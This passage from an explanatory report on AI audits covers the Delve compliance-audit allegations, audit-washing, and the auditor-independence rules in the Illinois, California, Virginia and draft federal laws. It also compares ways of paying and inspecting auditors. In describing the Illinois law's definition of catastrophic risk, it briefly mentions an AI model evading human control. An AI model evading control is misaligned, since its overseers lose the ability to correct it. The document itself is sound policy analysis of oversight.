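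Delve denies the central charge. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It also says that similar wording is normal because companies adopt standard controls, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are only starting points.

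Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later replied at greater length in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers for falling short of the company's standards as it grew. He offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and stopped all automation that touched the audit process. He also described the leak as a cyberattack by somebody who had bought the product under false pretences, and accused the anonymous writers of fabricating claims and choosing misleading screenshots.

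Standard templates can explain why hundreds of reports describe the same control, but they explain identical results poorly. If each company had only a 5% chance of a significant staff change during the period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or less than one in 500,000. Delve's best answer is that the leaked files were drafts, as Kaushik had told customers when the leak first became known. Auditors could in principle have replaced the ready-made conclusions after doing their own tests. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether they did.

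No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. DeepDelver identifies Accorp as one of two audit firms that handled almost all of Delve's recent customers. Accorp denies any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve by April, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP. The split is evidence that Delve's reputation was damaged, but it isn't evidence that Delve committed fraud.

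If DeepDelver is right about the two firms, the case would also show how an intermediary can increase the pressure on an auditor. An audit firm that gets most of its work through one platform risks losing hundreds of clients, not just one, if it gives a client a failing result. In the earlier calculation, *V* becomes far larger while the chance of exposure stays the same.

The price was another warning sign. DeepDelver's company negotiated Delve down from $15,000 to $6,000 for SOC 2, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour security test included. Even if Delve had spent all $6,000 on the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver reports receiving only an automated scan. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when these led to false answers to a buyer's questions. Customers like this one were partly responsible for misleading the buyers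 who relied on the reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that such customers may be legally liable if their certificates prove flawed.

### Audit-washing and honest narrow audits

Audit-washing means using an audit to give people more confidence in a product or company than the auditor's work supports. The audit may be superficial, or sound but too narrow to support the company's claims about it. Forging a certificate is a different offence, and rules about auditors' fees would not prevent it, because there may be no auditor to influence. *Indian origin ex-CEO of AiNet pays USD 1.8 million* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the former head of the data-centre company AiNet paid $1.8 million in August 2026 to resolve a false-claims case involving an allegedly falsified certification.

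A narrow audit can be honest. The hiring vendor might have only enough money to test warehouse jobs, or only enough applicants to test one version of the tool. Whether the audit is honest depends on why it was narrow and what the vendor told people afterwards.

| Evidence | Points to an honest narrow audit | Points to audit-washing |
|---|---|---|
| When the parties fixed the scope | Before anyone saw the results, for a reason the report gives | After the vendor's own tests had found a problem in the part they left out |
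| The auditor's test records | Dated tests on this vendor's data | Conclusions that predate the evidence, or results copied from another client |
| Changes between draft and final report | Corrections of factual errors | Removal of findings that the evidence supports |
| Earlier audits | The vendor discloses them, including the critical ones | The vendor dropped or buried a critical report, then hired another firm |
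| Public claims | They repeat the limits of the audit | They extend the conclusion to products or risks that nobody tested |

No single item in the table is conclusive. A vendor may change auditors because of price, and a marketing department may overstate a result that the engineers described correctly. HireVue's press release is an example of the last item. ORCAA had stated the limits of its audit in its report, so the publicity was at fault. If the allegations against Delve are true, the audits in that case were themselves faulty.

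An employer can check a vendor's public claims by comparing the audit report with the press release. The rest of the evidence is in contracts, drafts and working papers, which usually only the vendor and its auditor can see.

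## Rules and payment schemes that protect auditor independence

Laws can require some of that evidence to be made public, and can limit who may audit a company and how the company pays the auditor. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law although the Trump administration strongly opposed state rules for AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

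The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The audits concern "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An audit under this law would not cover bias in a hiring tool, and the vendor, which only licenses its language model, would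 not need one.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

The developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in such experts.

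The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor without copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding.

The auditor's report must contain:

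- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the names of everyone who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest;
- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

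Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

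The officials receive the redacted report too, and can't use the law to demand the full one. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators seem to have expected them to receive some, but developers don't have to send any. Brundage and colleagues propose giving regulators the full report in some cases.

### What Illinois leaves to the developer

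The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so it can look for a lenient one and replace a critical one the following year. The ban on financial interests might prevent an auditor from also selling advice to the developer, but the Illinois law doesn't define the term, and a firm could argue that a consulting contract is ordinary business. The law does stop the developer from keeping a bad report confidential. It also stops the developer from narrowing the audit's scope by contract, because the auditor has to cover all the duties in the law's main section.

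Those duties include writing, publishing and obeying a "frontier AI framework", which describes how the company handles ten subjects, such as the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law requires the company to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but sets none itself. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that completes more than 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and its next model completes 30%. The developer could raise the limit to 40%, publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days, and release the model. An auditor would have to check that the company had followed the procedure, but the law has no rule that would make a 40% limit too high.

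Some criteria come from outside the developer. Its framework must cover all ten subjects, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit therefore checks more than the developer's own promises, but it does not judge whether the developer's models are safe enough.

The penalty for skipping the audit or breaking the framework is at most $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, these are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. If a thorough audit costs more than $1 million, a developer would save money by skipping the first one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law does not list refusing the auditor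 access as an offence, though the Attorney General could argue that an audit without access does not meet the law's requirements.

A developer may instead comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose audit and reporting rules the state agency judges to be at least substantially equivalent. The White House accord would probably not qualify, since it creates no legal duty and doesn't define independence.

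### California's two laws

In September 2026, California chose instead to regulate the auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The final text of the first law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

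Designation is voluntary. A designated organisation may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but the payment terms must not depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management. Each year it must report any change in its funding that could affect its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as a conflict of interest, poor records or a lapse in cybersecurity.

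The market-rate rule has some value because a very high fee can work as a bribe. But it sets no minimum fee, and in Gujarat's pollution audits the market rate was too low to pay for honest measurements.

The law creates a way to recognise independent evaluators of AI, but developers do not have to use them, although a California State Senate press release quotes the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, as saying that it establishes independent evaluations. Legislators also dropped two stronger proposals. In the version that a California State Assembly committee analysed, a new state commission would have published minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply. The earliest versions of the bill that dealt with AI would have protected certified developers in court, first through a defence to liability for injuries and then through a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Under the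 final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it.

Dropping certified developers' protection from lawsuits probably helped auditors stay independent. A certificate that could defeat a lawsuit would be worth millions to a developer, giving it more reason to seek out whoever issued certificates most easily. Without that protection, though, fewer developers may bother to get certified.

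The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 unless they have joined a public register. It covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. If the hiring vendor commissions an audit only to reassure an employer, its auditor may not have to register. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* therefore overstates the law when it describes a ban on any unregistered AI audit.

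The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. Applied to a covered audit of the hiring vendor, they would work as follows.

| Rule for registered auditors | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | An auditor who owns shares in the vendor | A reasonable audit fee paid by the vendor |
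| No auditing of one's own work | A firm testing the bias monitor it built for the vendor | Selling advice on other matters, unless that relationship impairs independence |
| No seeking or accepting a job with the auditee during the audit | An auditor applying to the vendor halfway through | Joining the vendor the day after the audit ends |
| No former employee on the team within 12 months, if they had a material role in what is under audit | Last year's lead engineer auditing the scoring model | A former salesperson who had nothing to do with the model |

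An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for the auditee for 12 months after an audit. Without that ban, an auditor can write a favorable report in the hope of a job offer, as long as nobody discusses the job until the audit is over.

Licensed accountants do not have to follow these rules if they follow their profession's own code on independence. The agency that runs the register must also pass complaints about accountants to the state's accountancy board instead of removing them from the register itself. This avoids duplicate rules, but two auditors of the same product can answer to different authorities.

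The auditor's report has to state what the auditor did not assess and where access or evidence fell short. Such a statement would have made the limits of several audits of hiring software easier to see. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company, and neither California law makes the company publish it, so a vendor can still keep a critical report from the public.

### Virginia and Congress

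Virginia has so far ordered only a study. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) requires the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes such organisations, announced in April that Governor Abigail Spanberger had signed the act after legislators passed it by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

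Cliff Hayes, the delegate behind the bill, said in October that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner, 2026, *Delegate*). The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, expects a licensing bill early that year. Until the legislature passes one, Virginia places no duty on developers or auditors.

The federal proposal is more ambitious, but it is not law either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It is dated 2 June and had no bill number at that point. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, members would have to introduce it again.

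Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations. Applicants would have to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company they audit. This would address the risk that an auditor pleases one developer in the hope of winning work from another. But the rule would be hard to apply strictly, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a firm that depends on audit fees from those companies is hardly independent of the industry.

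The draft also addresses the weakness of self-written rules by having auditors judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. "Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a better test than whether the developer kept its promises, but two honest auditors could easily reach different answers. The center would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard, or if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. The risk of losing a licence gives auditors more reason to resist pressure from clients.

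The draft's table of contents includes a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so a federal law of this kind could replace the Illinois audit rather than add to it.

### Rules from standards bodies and evaluators

Standards bodies also set rules for auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, governs the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which contains the main rules on independence. A certifier may not offer consultancy on management systems to any company. It also may not carry out internal audits for the companies it certifies, and should wait at least two years after doing such an audit before certifying the same system. Staff who have advised a company should normally not take part in its certification audits for two years.

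This is stricter than California's one-year rule for former employees, and the ban on consultancy removes one source of future income. Certifiers also need accreditation, usually from a national body that reviews their files and watches some of their audits. But the company still picks and pays the certifier, and can switch to another when the contract ends.

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce, has a voluntary standard, AEF-1, for outside testers of AI models. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and freedom to report. A shared minimum makes it harder for a developer to pass over one evaluator for another that will accept worse terms, although the standard binds only those who adopt it.

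### Who else could choose and pay

None of these rules takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. Several other arrangements would, and each has a different weakness.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Route of influence it closes | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator appoints the auditor | The developer | Choosing a lenient auditor; narrowing the scope, if the regulator also sets it | The regulator may favour familiar firms or give way to political pressure |
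| A common fund pays, and a draw assigns the auditor | All developers, through a levy | Choosing a lenient auditor; softening a report to win the next audit | Too few experts for a real draw |
| An insurer commissions the audit | The developer, through its premium | Choosing a lenient auditor | The insurer ignores harm that it will not have to pay for |
| Customers commission the audit | Employers or other buyers | Choosing a lenient auditor | Each buyer waits for another to pay |
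| Government staff do the audit | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Choosing the auditor; selling it other work | Low public salaries, and officials who may want a job in the industry |

Britain's financial regulators already use **appointment by a regulator**: they can choose a "skilled person" to examine a bank and make the bank pay. An auditor chosen this way has to satisfy the regulator to get more work, which helps only if the regulator wants to know about problems. An official who has publicly praised a company's safety record, or whose minister wants its new data centre, might prefer a less thorough auditor.

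**A common fund** goes further because no single person picks the auditor. It was part of the reform that reduced false reports in Gujarat. It need not be expensive for hiring software. If 50 vendors each need a $40,000 audit, the fund needs $2 million. Repeating one audit in five at half the original cost adds $200,000, or $4,000 per vendor. Illinois law already makes large frontier developers share the state's cost of running the scheme, and a future law could add auditors' fees to the same bill.

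The supply of auditors is a bigger obstacle for frontier developers. Suppose six organisations are qualified to audit a developer, but two have recently advised it, one is led by its former staff and one is busy. The auditor would be drawn from the remaining two, so the company could guess which one it would get. The longer assignments that Duflo and colleagues suggest for complicated clients would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the staff.

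**Insurers** lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they should want accurate audits. But this incentive covers only losses they would have to pay for. If a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, and the policy pays out at most $50 million, the expected damage is $10 million a year, of which the insurer bears $500,000. The insurer has no reason to spend more than that on an audit, even one that would eliminate the danger. It also has little reason to look for bias against applicants who will never learn why they were rejected and so will never sue.

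**Customers** have a reason to pay for an audit because they rely on the report, but each would prefer that others paid. Suppose an audit of the hiring tool costs $100,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of 200 employers. It would be worth $400,000 to them in total, but no employer would gain enough to pay for it alone. An industry association could collect the money. Employers' interests also differ from those of applicants. In New York City, employers have to publish their tools' impact ratios, so they may want a flattering figure as much as the vendor does.

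**Public auditors** don't need fees from the organizations they examine. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to test frontier models, though it tests them with the developers' agreement. New York City's weak checks on bias audits show what can happen when officials have the authority but not the expertise. Public auditors can also come to see things as the industry does, especially if they hope to work in it.

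No method of choosing or paying auditors stops a company from withholding the audit results, so a law has to require publication, as Illinois's does.

### Inspecting the auditors

Another option is to let the developer choose its auditor and have someone check the auditor's work. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron, as proof that an auditor's reputation is at stake in every opinion. The case is at least as good an argument that this risk is not enough to keep auditors careful, since it did not stop Andersen from approving the books. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the PCAOB, whose inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and re-examine a sample of their audits. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy.

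In the earlier calculation, a small auditor of the hiring tool profits from leniency if the chance of exposure is below 16%. If inspectors re-examine one audit in five and detect leniency in 80% of the lenient ones, the chance is exactly 16% (0.2 × 0.8), and the auditor neither gains nor loses by being lenient. Inspection alone may therefore be too weak to outweigh the wish to keep a client, but a fine that doubles the auditor's loss from exposure would lower the threshold to 8%, and the same inspections would then make leniency unprofitable.

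Auditors may try to cheat the inspectors as well. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect and improved the files in advance. Some of the information came from people who had left the PCAOB to join KPMG. Unannounced inspections, and a waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they have inspected, would make this harder.

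AI auditing also lacks detailed standards like those PCAOB inspectors use to judge each audit. An inspector could recalculate women's selection rate from the hiring vendor's records, but would have much less guidance when deciding whether an auditor had interviewed enough people at a frontier developer. California's register is a modest start. It lets the public report misconduct, makes auditors keep their evidence for ten years and allows the agency to investigate complaints, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections.

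### Testing without the company's consent

Researchers and journalists who test a product uninvited have no contract to lose, so the developer has less influence over them. It can still threaten legal action or close their accounts. Terms of service often forbid fake profiles and automated queries, which are the standard tools for testing a hiring site for discrimination.

In the United States, the main worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In 2016 Christian Sandvig, an early author on algorithm audits, and other researchers, including Christo Wilson, who later led the pymetrics audit, sued the government because they wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers. In March 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that merely breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors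 not to charge good-faith security research, but a test for bias may not count.

Those decisions reduce the risk of prosecution but do not stop a company from suing for breach of contract or blocking the tester. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their products in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A company can make this promise quickly, but it can also withdraw the promise or decide that a critic did not act in good faith. A law could give the same protection and let a court decide whether the critic acted in good faith.

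The new state laws do little for outside testers. Illinois protects a developer's safety staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities, and requires the largest companies to give them an anonymous internal channel, but it gives outside testers no such protection. California's register should not hinder outside testers, because a journalist who submits invented résumés, for example, is testing a product's outputs rather than its maker's internal controls.

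Even with protection, outside testers see only what any user sees and can't test a model before release. Their uninvited tests are therefore most useful as a check on audits that companies pay for. If a vendor publishes a clean bias report and three universities find large gaps in the same tool, readers have reason to question the auditor.

### The case against compulsory audits

Opponents of mandates most often object to the cost. Northeastern University's fee for auditing pymetrics would be more than a tenth of yearly revenue for a vendor that earns $1 million, but negligible for a large competitor. Different rules in several states would multiply the expense, and Levi and colleagues, who advise companies on compliance, already describe the state laws as a patchwork.

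Legislators can meet much of this objection by exempting small companies and accepting one audit for several purposes. Illinois exempted small companies through a revenue test, and both Illinois and California made some provision for reusing audits. But a small vendor's tool can reject as many applicants as a large one's, and an exemption would leave it unaudited. A common fund that charged vendors in proportion to their revenue would keep those tools under audit.

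A harder objection is that audit methods are immature. Illinois tells auditors of frontier developers to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but few exist for judging catastrophic risk, and Brundage and colleagues considered their two highest levels of assurance infeasible as recently as January 2026. A mandate could write today's methods into law and make them hard to change, or create a large market for audit reports before enough people know how to write them. Local Law 144 shows the first risk, since it requires a calculation that can hide bias within particular jobs.

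Supporters of mandatory audits usually argue that auditors improve by auditing, and that companies won't open their files until someone makes them. METR's reviews of Anthropic became more critical with practice, which partly supports this argument. The argument is stronger for requiring checks that auditors can already do. They can check whether a developer tested a model before release, whether somebody had the authority to stop it, and whether the published summary matches the private results. A law can require those checks now and leave the judgement on whether a model is safe enough until auditors have better methods. The year's delay in Illinois before the first audits gives developers and auditors some time to prepare.

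Finally, critics fear that official audits could create false confidence, because they may reassure people more than equally shallow voluntary ones. A developer with a clean Illinois report could advertise that it had passed the state's safety audit, even though the auditor had found only that the developer substantially complied with the law and its own framework. The law's ban on misleading statements would help if the Attorney General enforced it against such claims.

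*Assessing AI* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, argues that no single scope or degree of independence suits every purpose, so whoever orders an assessment should decide what it is for before choosing its scope and assessor. A developer looking for faults in an unfinished product may learn most from its own staff, who know where to look. A regulator deciding whether to fine that developer needs an assessor the developer can't replace. By this test, the Illinois audit is reasonably well designed for checking whether a company follows its published procedures, but poorly designed for judging whether those procedures are good enough, because the company chooses the auditor and most of the thresholds.
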